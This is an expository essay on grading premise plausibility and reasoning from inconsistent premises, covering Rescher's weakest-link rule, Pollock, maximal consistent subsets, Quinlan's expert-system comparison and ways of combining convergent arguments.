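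Suppose a book contains 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The expected number of errors is three, and the chance that there are none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The weakest-link rule gives "every claim in this book is true" an index of 0.99. Rescher could allow that "this book contains an error" is also highly plausible, since on his scale a claim and its denial can both have high grades. But then an index of 0.99 doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the whole book.

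Makinson also uses the preface to show that the trouble doesn't come from the mathematics of probability. The textbook writer assigned no numbers to his statements. He knew only that he had made many of them and might be wrong about any one.

### Premises of the form "if A, then usually B"

So far the premises have entailed the conclusion. Often they don't, because one of them is a rule with exceptions. "Nancy is a cephalopod" and "cephalopods usually lack external shells" do not entail that Nancy lacks an external shell. Walton distinguishes conditionals that allow no exceptions, which always have a value of 1, from "might-conditionals", which hold in most typical cases and can have any value from 0 to 1. He notes that Rescher's 1976 rules cover only conditionals that allow no exceptions.

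Walton proposes to treat the conditional as one more linked premise and take the minimum of all the values. In his example, two premises have values of 0.8 and 0.6, and the rule that leads from them to the conclusion has a value of 0.4, so the conclusion gets 0.4. He compares this with multiplying all three, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.19. He also quotes a rule from Intelliware, a 1986 source on expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Intelliware takes the minimum of the premises and multiplies it by the value of the rule, which gives 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. (Walton uses the name "product rule" for both kinds of multiplication, but they differ whenever an argument has more than one uncertain premise.)

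The methods respond differently when we change the premises:

| Method | Premises 0.8 and 0.6, rule 0.4 | Both premises certain | Further premise at 0.9 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of all values | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Minimum of the premises, times the rule | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Product of all values | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Because the rule is the weakest link here, the minimum makes the conclusion as plausible as it would be if we were sure of the premises. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) contains two principles that exclude this. The first is that adding an uncertain premise must make an argument weaker. The second is that an argument that uses a defeasible rule must be weaker than each of the arguments for its premises. The minimum violates both. Intelliware's method violates the first, as the last column shows. The full product satisfies both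 as long as the rule has a value between 0 and 1.

Both results can also be read as probabilities. Suppose that the conclusion is true in 40 per cent of the cases in which both premises are true. (That is hardly "usually", which suggests that Walton did not intend the 0.4 as a frequency.) If the premises are independent, both are true with probability 0.48, and the probability that the premises and the conclusion are all true is about 0.19, the full product. If the less probable premise entails the other, both are true with probability 0.6, and the probability that all three are true is 0.24, Intelliware's figure. Both figures are again lower bounds on the conclusion's probability, since the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. In the independent case, at least one premise is false with probability 0.52, so the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.71.

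Rescher objects to multiplying a premise's plausibility by the rule's. A rule that lets us infer any claim Q from any claim P is as bad as a rule can be, so its value should be 0. The product is then 0 whatever Q is, which makes every claim wholly implausible. A rule that lets us infer "Q or not Q" from any claim P can't go wrong, so its value should be 1. The product is then pl(P). But "Q or not Q" is a logical truth and has an index of 1, so pl(P) would have to be 1 whatever P is. Rescher concludes that we can't assign plausibilities to rules without considering the claims to which we apply them.

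This argument works only if the product is meant to be the exact plausibility of the conclusion. If the product is a lower bound, the first rule implies only that Q has an index of at least 0, and the second implies only that a logical truth is at least as plausible as P, both of which are correct. Rescher leaves out "at least", the same mistake he criticises Walton for in this reply. If the objection refuted the product, it would also refute Walton's minimum, since the minimum of pl(P) and 0 is 0, and the minimum of pl(P) and 1 is pl(P).

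### Pollock's case for the minimum

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) gives the fullest defence of using the minimum for arguments with uncertain steps. Pollock defines an argument's strength as the degree of justification it would give its conclusion if no other arguments were relevant. This definition avoids the problem about floors, because other support for the conclusion doesn't count towards the argument's strength.

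Pollock holds that a deductive argument is exactly as strong as its least justified premise. Suppose 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, Pollock argues, we could never be justified in using the 100 premises together. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock holds that valid reasoning from justified premises always gives a justified conclusion, so adding premises can't by itself weaken an argument.

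Pollock extends this to defeasible arguments by moving the defeasible steps into separate small arguments. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, we can suppose P, infer Q, and then drop the supposition and conclude "if P, then Q". This conditional depends on no premises, so its degree of justification depends only on how good a reason P is for Q. Doing this for every defeasible step leaves a deductive argument from the original premises and these conditionals, and its strength is the minimum of their values. Applied to Walton's example, Pollock's principle gives 0.4.

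The engineer's practice has another explanation, however. She needs only a girder that is strong enough, and she builds in a margin so that a few small errors in her 100 measurements won't matter. "This girder is strong enough" can therefore be much more probable than "all 100 measurements are correct". It would be different if a single error were fatal. Suppose a bridge had 100 joints, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, and would collapse if any of them failed. Its chance of standing would be only 0.37, even though its weakest joint was 99 per cent reliable, and no sensible engineer would open it to traffic.

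Pollock applies the principle to lotteries too. In a fair lottery, we have a strong reason to think that a given ticket will lose. But we have equally strong reasons to think that each of the others will lose, and together these make an argument that the given ticket will win. By the weakest-link principle, this argument is as strong as the argument that it will lose. Pollock concludes that the two arguments defeat each other and that we should not believe of any ticket that it will lose. This result, which he calls collective defeat, keeps us from believing that all the tickets will lose. But it also treats the two arguments as equally strong when the odds against a ticket are a million to one, so it doesn't help someone decide what to pay for a ticket.

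The principle can favour one side in an uneven lottery. Pollock describes a lottery with ten tickets, where ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning and each of the others has a chance of about one in nine. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. The argument that it will win depends on the nine others all losing, and each of those premises has a probability of only about 0.89. The principle therefore makes the argument for ticket 1 winning the weaker one, so we may believe that ticket 1 will lose. That seems right, but the argument for ticket 1 winning is weak mainly because its nine premises are so unlikely to be true together, and the minimum of their probabilities doesn't reflect that.

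*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) reports a broader objection from Kevin Korb, who argued that one can turn almost any inductive inference into a lottery, so collective defeat would threaten many beliefs besides those about tickets. The paper rejects his argument, but even without it, Pollock's principle gives the two sides of a fair lottery the same strength.

### Where the minimum helps and where it misleads

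The minimum is a good guide to which premise to check first. If Arlene's second premise is much weaker than her first, Lester should ask about the second, and Arlene should look for evidence for it. The minimum also shows the lowest standard of evidence on which an argument relies. A historian who accepts no evidence weaker than a signed document can truthfully say that her whole argument meets that standard, however many documents it uses.

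The minimum, unlike the product, can also be used when the grades are only a ranking. This may be the best defence of Rescher's choice, since his numbers probably give only an order. But the result is still not a probability, and a claim that depends on thirty highly ranked premises all being true may still be very unlikely.

Sometimes the minimum does equal the probability of the conjunction, because the premises are either all true or all false. Suppose the claims about ten Monday sailings come from a single harbour log instead of the pilot's memory. The log has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, with every entry right, and a 20 per cent chance of being a forgery, with every entry wrong. Each claim then has a probability of 0.8, and so does the conjunction of all ten. The same entries would support the conjunction much less if the clerk had made independent mistakes. In general, the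 minimum is an upper limit, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member.

The minimum is also exactly right in Dubois and Prade's possibilistic logic. There, a claim is certain to the extent that every situation in which it is false is hard to regard as possible. These degrees of certainty don't measure how often claims are true. "A and B" is false if either member is false, so it is only as certain as the member whose failure is easier to regard as possible, no matter how many other ways the conjunction could fail. Another way these degrees differ from Rescher's index is that, with consistent information, a claim and its denial can't both have a degree above 0.

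Taking the minimum misleads most when we compare arguments of different lengths. Suppose one argument has a single premise at 0.7, and another has twenty independent premises at 0.75, all of which must be true. The second argument ranks higher because its minimum is higher. But if the grades are probabilities, the chance that all twenty premises are true is only about 0.003. Someone who checks each step of a long plan and finds nothing wrong can make the same mistake, as can a court that asks separately about each thing a claimant has to prove.

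The error is small when there are only a few premises and each is close to certain. Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, one whose possible error we can calculate. A simple way to do that is to add up the premises' probabilities of being false. If three premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all three are true is at least 0.97, whether or not they are independent. For ten such premises, it is at least 0.9. For a hundred, the probabilities of being false add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

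Dubois and Prade acknowledge that the minimum doesn't distinguish an argument with one weak premise from an argument with several equally weak ones. They describe a remedy that keeps each argument's full list of grades and compares the lists from the weakest grade upwards. An argument with one premise at 0.6 then ranks above an argument with two premises at 0.6. But an argument with twenty premises at 0.75 still ranks above an argument with one premise at 0.7, because the comparison stops as soon as the weakest grades differ.

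## Conclusions from premises that contradict one another

The weakest-link rule applies only to consistent premises, but the claims that Rescher most wants to grade are often in conflict. Suppose the harbour log records that the ferry ran last Monday. According to the timetable, a ferry that runs on a Monday calls at a small island. An islander remembers that it did not call. Let p be "the ferry ran last Monday" and q be "the ferry called at the island last Monday". The three claims, graded by their sources, are:

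- p (0.9)
- if p then q (0.7)
- not-q (0.5)

Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot.

Classical logic, the standard logic of valid argument, doesn't help us decide what to believe here, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The three claims even prove that the harbour master is a spy:

1. The ferry ran, and if it ran, it called at the island. So it called at the island.
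2. So either it called at the island or the harbour master is a spy.
3. But it did not call at the island. So the harbour master is a spy.

Every step is valid, and a similar proof shows that he is not a spy. When the premises cannot all be true, no argument from them can have true premises and a false conclusion, so every conclusion follows. According to Brown's *Rational Inconsistency and Reasoning* (1992), the classical advice is to find another set of premises. That is reasonable, but the reasoner still has to choose the new set.

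### Maximal consistent subsets

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, draw conclusions from the consistent parts of an inconsistent set. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection from the set to which no further claim of the set can be added without contradiction. The selection containing only p is consistent but not maximal, since we can add not-q to it. The ferry claims have three maximal consistent subsets:

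| Claims kept | Claim dropped | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p; if p then q | not-q | The ferry ran and called at the island |
| p; not-q | if p then q | The ferry ran but did not call |
| if p then q; not-q | p | The ferry did not run |

Classical logic is safe within each subset, because each is consistent. The remaining question is how to combine their results. Rescher and Manor define two kinds of consequence:

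- A claim is a weak consequence of the set if it follows from at least one maximal consistent subset.
- A claim is an inevitable consequence if it follows from all of them.

They consider the weak consequences too broad and the inevitable consequences too narrow, as the ferry example shows. Its weak consequences include both p and not-p, and both q and not-q. Its inevitable consequences include none of the three original claims. Apart from logical truths, the only inevitable consequence we can state using just p and q is "if q then p", meaning that if the ferry called at the island, it ran, which is obvious without the harbour log.

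*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) lists three further definitions that use no grades. One accepts only what follows from the claims that belong to every maximal consistent subset, but here there are no such claims. Another uses only the largest of these subsets, but all three have two members, so this excludes none. The last accepts a weak consequence if its negation is not also a weak consequence, which again yields only "if q then p". Counting members can give odd results in larger cases. Batens imagines a discussion in which ninety-eight participants each contradict everyone else, and two agree with each other. The two form the largest consistent group, so their views prevail.

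Rescher and Manor's middle way is to select the best maximal consistent subsets by some criterion of preference, then accept what follows from every subset selected. Most of their paper discusses possible criteria.

### Letting the grades decide

We can use the plausibility index to choose which premise to drop. In the ferry example, the least plausible premise is not-q, at 0.5. If we drop it, we can conclude from p and "if p then q" that the ferry called at the island. The remaining premises are consistent, so we can now apply the weakest-link rule, which gives this conclusion an index of at least 0.7.

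Now suppose the islander finds a diary entry that he wrote on Monday evening, which raises the index of not-q to 0.8. The weakest claim is then "if p then q", at 0.7. We drop it and conclude that the ferry ran but did not call. Our conclusion about q has reversed, although the log and the timetable are unchanged.

If the diary had raised not-q only to 0.7, the last two claims would be tied. We would have two preferred subsets, one containing p and "if p then q" and the other containing p and not-q. The first implies q and the second contains not-q, but both contain p, so we could conclude only p. That seems right, since we have no better reason to trust the timetable than to trust the islander.

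When conflicts overlap, dropping the weakest claim in each one can remove a claim that should stay. Nico Roos gives an abstract example in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, which we can make concrete. Suppose "the ferry ran" has an index of 0.5, "neither the ferry nor the bus ran" has 0.6, and "the bus ran" has 0.8. The first two claims conflict, so someone who starts with them drops "the ferry ran". The last two also conflict, so "neither the ferry nor the bus ran" is dropped too. Nothing that remains conflicts with "the ferry ran", so it should be restored.

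We can avoid this by starting with the most reliable claim. Roos's procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the premises from the most reliable to the least.
2. Start with an empty set and take the premises in that order.
3. Add each premise if it is consistent with those already in the set. Otherwise skip it.
4. If the ranking contains ties or gaps, repeat the procedure for every way of completing the ranking, and accept what follows from all the resulting sets.

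In the example, the procedure adds "the bus ran" first, skips "neither the ferry nor the bus ran", and still adds "the ferry ran". Because it always gives priority to the more plausible claim, it only needs the claims ranked by plausibility and never adds up indices.

### Bizet and Verdi

Rescher first used a procedure of this kind in *Hypothetical Reasoning*, a book about suppositions we know to be false. In an example Roos repeats, we believe that Bizet was French, that Verdi was Italian, and that compatriots are people who share a nationality. If we then suppose that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, we have to give up one of these beliefs. We would keep the definition of "compatriot", but we have no reason to give up one composer's nationality rather than the other's.

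Rescher sorts the premises into ranked categories. We choose a maximal consistent subset of the top category, add as many premises as we consistently can from the second, and continue downwards. If we rank the supposition and the definition above the two facts about nationality, either Bizet stays French and Verdi becomes French, or Verdi stays Italian and Bizet becomes Italian. Both outcomes imply that the two composers would have been both French or both Italian.

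Rescher returned to the example in his 2009 book *Aporetics*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he added that the wording of a question can break the tie. If someone asks what nationality Bizet would have had as a countryman of Verdi's, the question implies that we should keep Verdi Italian. So the ranking in such cases need not reflect how well supported the claims are, since we are equally sure of both nationalities.

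### Related systems

In *Preferred Subtheories*, Brewka (1989) developed much the same method for default reasoning, which uses rules with exceptions. He orders premises by reliability, allows some pairs to have no order, and bases proofs on the most reliable premises. To handle Nancy the cephalopod, we can rank "if Nancy is a nautilus, she has an external shell" above "if Nancy is a cephalopod, she has no external shell". While we know only that she is a cephalopod, we can keep both rules and conclude that she has no external shell. Once we learn that she is a nautilus, we have to skip the second rule.

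Roos reports that he and Brewka worked independently and that both draw conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets. He doubts that his logic suits default rules, because it treats them as ordinary conditionals, which also let us infer that the condition is false when the conclusion is false. "Someone who owns a driving licence may drive a car" is a good default rule, but it doesn't follow that someone who may not drive has no licence, since he might be drunk. Roos thinks the logic works better for combining reports from sources that are not fully reliable. In his example, one system identifies an aircraft as a Dakota while another measures its speed at one and a half times the speed of sound. A Dakota cannot fly that fast, and the speed measurement is more reliable, so we drop the identification.

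*Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories* notes that researchers have repeatedly reused and reinvented the idea in other areas, including voting and combining the judgments of a group.

All these definitions require us to find the maximal consistent subsets, which can be very hard when claims contain words such as "all" and "some". In *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms*, Batens (2000) shows how to reason without finding them first. He takes the definitions that use no ranking and reconstructs them as logics with provisional proofs. Each line of a proof lists the claims that must behave consistently for the line to stand. If a later line shows that one of them does not, the reasoner withdraws the earlier line, and restores it if further steps remove the problem. A reasoner who has to stop early can still act on the lines that stand at that point.

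### Breaking a chain at its weakest link

Rescher's *Aporetics* applies the same approach to philosophy. Its opening chapter, *The Nature of Apories* (Rescher, 2009), defines an apory as a group of claims that are individually plausible but jointly incompatible. Aporetics is the study of how to resolve such groups. We compare the plausibility of the claims and reject the least plausible to remove the inconsistency.

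One of his examples comes from Greek ethics:

1. If virtuous action does not produce happiness, it is pointless and gives nobody a motive.
2. Virtuous action has a point and gives people a strong motive.
3. Virtuous action does not always produce happiness.

These claims have the same form as the ferry claims, with the third as p, the first as "if p then q" and the second as not-q. Again, rejecting any one of the three removes the contradiction, and Rescher finds ancient defenders of each choice. The Stoics rejected the first claim, since they thought virtue valuable even if it brings no happiness. Sextus Empiricus, who treated morality as local custom, rejected the second, as did Thrasymachus, who treated it as the will of the rulers. Plato and the Epicureans rejected the third. Rescher says we can learn from logic only that we must abandon at least one claim, and that we need good judgment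 to decide which. He doesn't claim that this judgment guarantees a true result.

There is another way to resolve the contradiction in the virtue example. The first claim is about virtue that does not produce happiness, while the third is only that virtue does not *always* produce it. Someone could hold that virtue usually produces happiness, that this is motive enough, and that virtue would be pointless only if it never did. All three claims would then be true. Rescher recommends this kind of move in his 1992 reply to critics, where he says that philosophers can nearly always avoid an inconsistency by drawing a distinction, which splits a claim in two so that they can give up one part and keep the other.

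Such moves are harder to fit into his description of aporetics as a process of reduction that brings order to the insights we already have. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that real inquiries often resolve a conflict by adding something new. When Uranus did not move as predicted, astronomers dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, but they also proposed an eighth, Neptune, which explained the motion. The reviewer considers the defence that aporetics covers only the stage of finding an inconsistency and deleting a claim, but calls it artificial because we may not know which claim to delete until we can explain what went wrong.

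The ferry example supports the reviewer. The best account of Monday may be that the ferry set out, met a storm and turned back before reaching the island. This fits the log and the islander's memory, and explains why the timetable was wrong that day. None of the three subsets includes a storm. We can use the method to drop the timetable claim if it has the lowest grade, but not to come up with the storm that would justify dropping it.

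### Quinlan's comparison

*Consistency and Plausible Inference* (Quinlan, 1982), which the computer scientist J. Ross Quinlan wrote for the RAND Corporation, compared this approach with two others on the same inconsistent evidence. The evidence consisted of ten assertions about five economic indicators, which Quinlan adapted from a logic exercise. Each assertion had a "validity" from 0 to 1. For example, "stocks will fall" had 0.55, "interest rates won't fall" had 0.75, and "if there is a high deficit, stocks will fall" had 0.8. Quinlan graded the two halves of each "if and only if" assertion separately. The task was to predict all five indicators together. Quinlan presented the comparison at an artificial intelligence conference in *Consistency and Plausible Reasoning* (Quinlan, 1983).

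The first system, Prospector, was an advisory program for geologists. It calculated the probability of each claim from the evidence. Quinlan had to rewrite the assertions and modify the program before it could run the example. It then produced a probability for every indicator without indicating that the assertions were inconsistent.

The second, Quinlan's own program INFERNO, calculated upper and lower limits for each probability and found the inconsistency. One chain of reasoning put the probability that interest rates would fall at 0.29 or more, while the assertion that they wouldn't fall limited it to 0.25 or less. INFERNO listed four small changes to the validities, any one of which would remove the conflict. Quinlan instead removed the weakest assertion, that stocks would fall, and ran the program again.

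The third system, Ponderosa, looked for maximal consistent subsets. It ranked them by the estimated probability that all the dropped assertions were false, and left the final choice to the user. For illustration, Quinlan chose to drop two assertions: that stocks would fall, and that they would fall if there was a high deficit. The table gives the results, with Quinlan's yes-or-no reading of each:

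| Prediction | Prospector | INFERNO | Ponderosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks will fall | 0.64, yes | 0.36 to 0.50, no | no |
| Interest rates will fall | 0.08, no | 0.14 to 0.25, no | no |
| Taxes will be raised | 0.27, no | 0.29 to 0.40, no | no |
| Bonds will rise | 0.59, yes | 0.29 to 1, undecided | yes |
| There will be a high deficit | 0.66, yes | 0.45 to 0.63, yes | yes |

Quinlan objected that the first two sets of predictions conflict with strong assertions. Prospector's predictions violate "stocks will fall only if bonds rise and taxes are raised", which has a validity of 0.8. INFERNO's violate the assertion that a high deficit will make stocks fall, which has the same validity. But the ten assertions can't all be true, so any complete forecast must violate at least one. Prospector's predictions violate only that one, and Ponderosa ranked removing it as the best option. INFERNO's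 predictions violate the two assertions that Quinlan chose to drop when he used Ponderosa. So his example doesn't show that Ponderosa makes better predictions. Its advantage is that the user can see which assertions the forecast violates.

When Roos's stepwise procedure is applied to the same evidence and reaches the two assertions at 0.8, it can add either of them but not both. If it keeps the one about the deficit, it ends with Prospector's predictions, and if it keeps the other, it ends with Ponderosa's. The two sets differ only about stocks, so a cautious forecaster would make the other four predictions and say nothing about stocks.

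Ponderosa also made a mistake. One of the six ways it listed to restore consistency was to drop "stocks will fall" and "interest rates won't fall", but the remaining assertions are still inconsistent. If there is a high deficit, they imply that interest rates both will and won't fall. If there isn't, they imply that stocks and interest rates will fall and bonds will rise, a combination that another assertion rules out. Finding this contradiction requires considering the two cases separately, which Ponderosa apparently didn't do.

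Quinlan suggested using Ponderosa to choose a consistent subset of the assertions and INFERNO to calculate how well that subset supports each conclusion. Using both programs helps because a conclusion can follow validly from assertions that are themselves doubtful. If all the assertions in the subset he chose are true, bonds are certain to rise, but INFERNO calculated only that the probability of a rise is between 0.11 and 1.

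### How to divide the premises

The method's results depend on how we divide the information into premises. Suppose one witness says the ferry ran and it was raining, and another says the ferry did not run and it was windy. If each statement is a single premise, we can keep only one of them, so neither the rain nor the wind is an inevitable consequence. If we split the statements into four premises, only the two about the ferry conflict. The rain and the wind then belong to every maximal consistent subset, so we can accept both.

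Batens replies that the method suits cases where each premise comes from a different source. In a discussion, for instance, we can treat everything one participant says as a single premise. Roos argues for keeping statements whole because if part of what someone tells us is wrong, we should distrust the rest. He accepts that we might treat scientific theories more generously when they cover different subjects and conflict only where they overlap, but he thinks the sceptical policy is better for systems that must act on their information.

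Neither reply justifies a general rule. If a harbour log may be a forgery, its entries are likely to be right or wrong together, so it makes sense to treat them as one premise. But a witness who misremembers the ferry may still be right about the rain. Batens himself then extends the method so that, when one participant asserts two things and the others dispute only the first, the second can be kept. How we should divide the premises therefore depends on whether a source's errors tend to occur together, and we can't learn that from the logical form of its statements.

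The choice matters more when premises are graded by plausibility. A conjunction is only as plausible as its weaker half, so if we enter only the conjunction, a conflict with the weaker half can make us lose the stronger half too.

### Too many subsets

The number of maximal consistent subsets can grow very quickly. A set of ten unrelated pairs of contradictory claims has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, maximal consistent subsets, because we can choose either member of each pair. With thirty pairs there are more than a billion. Quinlan had tested Ponderosa only on small tasks, with fewer than 100 relations and propositions. It took about six seconds on the economic example, while INFERNO took just over one.

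A complete ranking removes most of the problem. With no ties or gaps, the stepwise procedure goes through the premises once and ends with a single set, so thirty contradictory pairs require only sixty consistency checks, though a single check can still be difficult if the premises are complicated. Roos says the number of possible results can grow exponentially when there are many inconsistencies and too little is known about which premises are more reliable. Quinlan reduced the work by having Ponderosa abandon any option already worse than the best ones it had found. This helps someone who wants a few good options rather than the conclusions that follow from all of them.

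### Brown's objection about reductio

Rescher also took a different approach to inconsistency in *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1980), where he and Robert Brandom gave up the rule that any two premises imply their conjunction. As Brown explains, a set of premises then has only the consequences that its members have individually. In the ferry example, q no longer follows from the premises, because neither p nor "if p then q" implies it alone. The premises therefore don't produce a contradiction that could be used to prove that the harbour master is a spy.

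Brown objects that this logic can't account for reductio ad absurdum, in which we test a claim by adding it to what we already accept. If a contradiction follows, we reject the new claim or one of the old ones. In Rescher and Brandom's system, adding a claim adds only its own consequences, so a claim that is consistent on its own can never be absurd given the others. Yet Rescher's method of resolving inconsistencies requires us to notice that claims conflict.

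Brown prefers a logic by P. K. Schotch and R. E. Jennings that lets us combine premises to some extent. We divide the premises into consistent groups, and the set's level of incoherence is the smallest number of groups needed. A new claim is absurd relative to the set if adding it raises that level. The claims p and "if p then q" need only one group. Adding not-q raises the number to two, so not-q is absurd relative to the other claims. With two groups, at least two of any three premises must be in the same group, so we may infer that at least one pair of the three is jointly true. For the ferry claims, this amounts to "if q then p", the same modest result we reached using inevitable consequences.

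In his 1992 reply, Rescher says that his system can handle reductio without giving anything up if we treat the accepted premises as one long conjunction, which lets us use them together as in classical logic. He welcomes the Schotch and Jennings approach as a supplement, but argues that a contradiction doesn't show which claim is at fault, since a new claim may only reveal a problem that was already there.

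His second point is right, as the levels in the ferry example show. Whichever of the three claims we add last raises the level from one to two, so the rise can't show that the last claim is at fault. His first point works if the premises we already accept are consistent. If they aren't, their conjunction is a contradiction and implies everything, which is what the system was meant to avoid. Brown's objection therefore still applies when we test a new claim against beliefs that already conflict. He mentions early quantum theory, which physicists went on using although they knew it was inconsistent. They kept the conflicting parts separate until Wolfgang Pauli showed that the theory still led to an absurdity.

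The objection doesn't affect the method of maximal consistent subsets, which keeps the rule about conjunctions and applies it within each consistent subset. Each check in the stepwise procedure is a reductio, because we add a premise, look for a contradiction and leave the premise out if we find one.

### How much depends on the ranking

We could conclude almost nothing from the ferry claims until we graded them, and then the grade of a single claim determined whether we concluded q, not-q or neither. It is fair to object that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the ranking. Rescher would probably agree, since he thought that logic can recognise an inconsistency but that resolving it is, in words Batens quotes, "inevitably an extralogical matter". But the conclusion can then be no more trustworthy than the ranking.

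A small change in the grades can also have too large an effect. As the index of not-q rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the procedure switches from accepting q to accepting not-q. But if the indices are the chances that each source is right, the sources' errors are independent, and all four combinations of p and q were equally likely beforehand, the probability of q falls only from 0.48 to 0.46. At 0.69, the procedure accepts q even though q is slightly more likely to be false than true. Once it has accepted p, the procedure leaves out the chance that the ferry never ran, which accounts for part of the probability of not-q.

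Roos's version doesn't require us to rank every pair of premises. If two sources are about equally good, we can leave their premises unranked and accept only what follows whichever premise we prefer. This prevents a tiny difference between the sources from deciding the matter, but we still have to judge which differences are too small to count.

A ranking also lets one good source defeat any number of poorer ones. If twenty islanders, each rated 0.6, say that the ferry did not call, the best-source rule still gives not-q an index of 0.6, so the timetable, at 0.7, prevails. Roos accepts this consequence. In his example, sight normally prevails over hearing however many people heard the object, because echoes and the slow speed of sound can mislead them all. His defence is good when the poorer sources are likely to share an error. But if the islanders were watching from different places and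 could not confer, their agreement would be hard to explain unless the ferry had stayed away.

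## Several separate arguments for one conclusion

To weigh the agreement of the twenty islanders properly, we need to know when several premises make separate arguments rather than a single one, and how much separate arguments together support the same conclusion.

### Chains and ropes

In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only together, while in a convergent argument each supports it on its own. Walton tells them apart by asking what happens when one premise fails. Arlene argues that Nasir is a Christian because he went to church and everyone who goes to church is a Christian. If he never went to church, the other premise gives no support to her conclusion. Walton contrasts this with an example from a 1965 book by Windes and Hastings, in which a debater gives three reasons to think the corn crop is failing in Dullnia, an imaginary country: Dullnia is buying corn on the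 world market, an agricultural expert who went there says the crop is failing, and there has been a drought. If the expert turns out to be a fraud, the purchases and the drought still support the conclusion.

Some premises are neither linked nor convergent in this sense. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, describes a witness who has been reliable in the past. The witness's testimony is some reason to believe his claim even without this record. The record strengthens the testimony but is no reason by itself to believe the claim.

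In a 1982 talk, Rescher drew a similar contrast between arguments that are like chains, which a single flaw can break, and arguments that are like ropes, whose fibres overlap. A rope-like argument is as strong as all its premises together, so one false premise does not refute it. Nobody taped the talk, and Johnson and Blair, who were in the audience, report it from memory.

The rope is a good image for convergent arguments, but it doesn't fit Rescher's own best-source rule, under which several arguments together would support a conclusion only as strongly as the best one does alone.

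### The maximum, and the university fire

Walton's rule for convergent arguments has the same effect. Suppose Virgil and Vanessa each say that there is a fire in the university, and Virgil is much the more reliable. Walton says the conclusion should be at least as plausible as the most plausible premise, which is Virgil's. (He first states the rule without "at least", as he did with the weakest-link rule.)

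Often each of the separate arguments has linked premises of its own. Walton's example has two such arguments for the conclusion that there is a fire:

- A passerby reported smoke (0.9), and if a passerby reported smoke, there is a fire (0.2).
- The fire chief reported a fire (0.6), and if the fire chief reported a fire, there is one (0.8).

Taking the highest of the four values would give 0.9, but that value belongs to a premise that is almost useless without its weak partner. Walton's "maxmin" rule first takes the minimum within each linked argument, then the maximum of the results:

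max{min(0.9, 0.2), min(0.6, 0.8)} = max{0.2, 0.6} = 0.6.

Walton defends the maximum rule, like the minimum rule, by considering what a critic has to do. To defeat a convergent argument, the critic has to answer every line of it, so he might as well start with the strongest. If he discredits the fire chief, the passerby's argument remains, and the conclusion's value falls to 0.2.

This means the weaker argument matters only if the stronger one fails. Even if Vanessa were as reliable as Virgil and had seen the flames from the other side of the building, her report would add nothing to his. Windes and Hastings, whose advice Walton uses, thought that the number of arguments could matter as well as their plausibility. The "at least" version of the rule is compatible with this because it sets only a minimum, but it gives no guidance on how far above that minimum to go.

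### The certainty-factor formula

Intelliware's rule for expert systems does let separate arguments add up. If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b − ab.

Walton repeats an example about whether a certain Stock 12 is volatile. Under one rule, it is volatile if it is high-tech (0.9) and in demand (0.6). The program multiplies the lower of these values, 0.6, by the rule's own value, also 0.6, to get 0.36. Under another rule, the stock is volatile if it is a new issue (0.8) or heavily traded (0.4). Here the program multiplies the higher value, 0.8, by the rule's value of 0.7 to get 0.56. The combined factor is 0.36 + 0.56 − (0.36 × 0.56), or about 0.72. Walton's method of taking the maximum would give 0.56.

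The formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent things happens, which is sometimes what we want. Prakken gives the example of a suspect who may have been in Amsterdam on a certain morning. Albert says he saw the suspect in the Vondelpark at 9.00, and Bill says he saw him at Central Station at 10.30. Suppose each sighting has a 0.8 chance of being correct, independently of the other. The suspect was in Amsterdam if either sighting is correct, and the chance of that is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64, or 0.96. Prakken at first denied that the two reports reinforce each other, because each sighting, if correct, proves the conclusion by itself. He changed his mind in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019), because each witness may be wrong.

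Walton objects to the formula because the two arguments may share a premise. Suppose both depend on the claim that Stock 12 is high-tech, which has a probability of 0.6, and nothing else in them is in doubt. The formula gives 0.84, but both arguments fail if the stock is not high-tech, so they support the conclusion only to 0.6.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) makes the point more generally, in a study of the same formula in MYCIN, an early medical expert system. It concludes that the only reasonable assumption for combining such factors is that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change how likely the other is. The paper adds that MYCIN's way of handling "and" and "or" within a rule violates this assumption. Intelliware's minimum and maximum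 in the stock example are operations of that kind.

### What a second witness adds

When two people report the same fact, we can calculate the effect of the second report with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. In the theorem's simplest form, we divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then multiply the odds on the claim by the result.

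Pollock imagines hearing from Brown that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then hearing the same from Smith. Suppose the odds were even beforehand, and Brown is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. His report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If Smith is equally reliable and independent of Brown, his report raises them to 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if Smith only repeats whatever Brown says, then once Brown has made his report, Smith would say the same thing whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 0.80.

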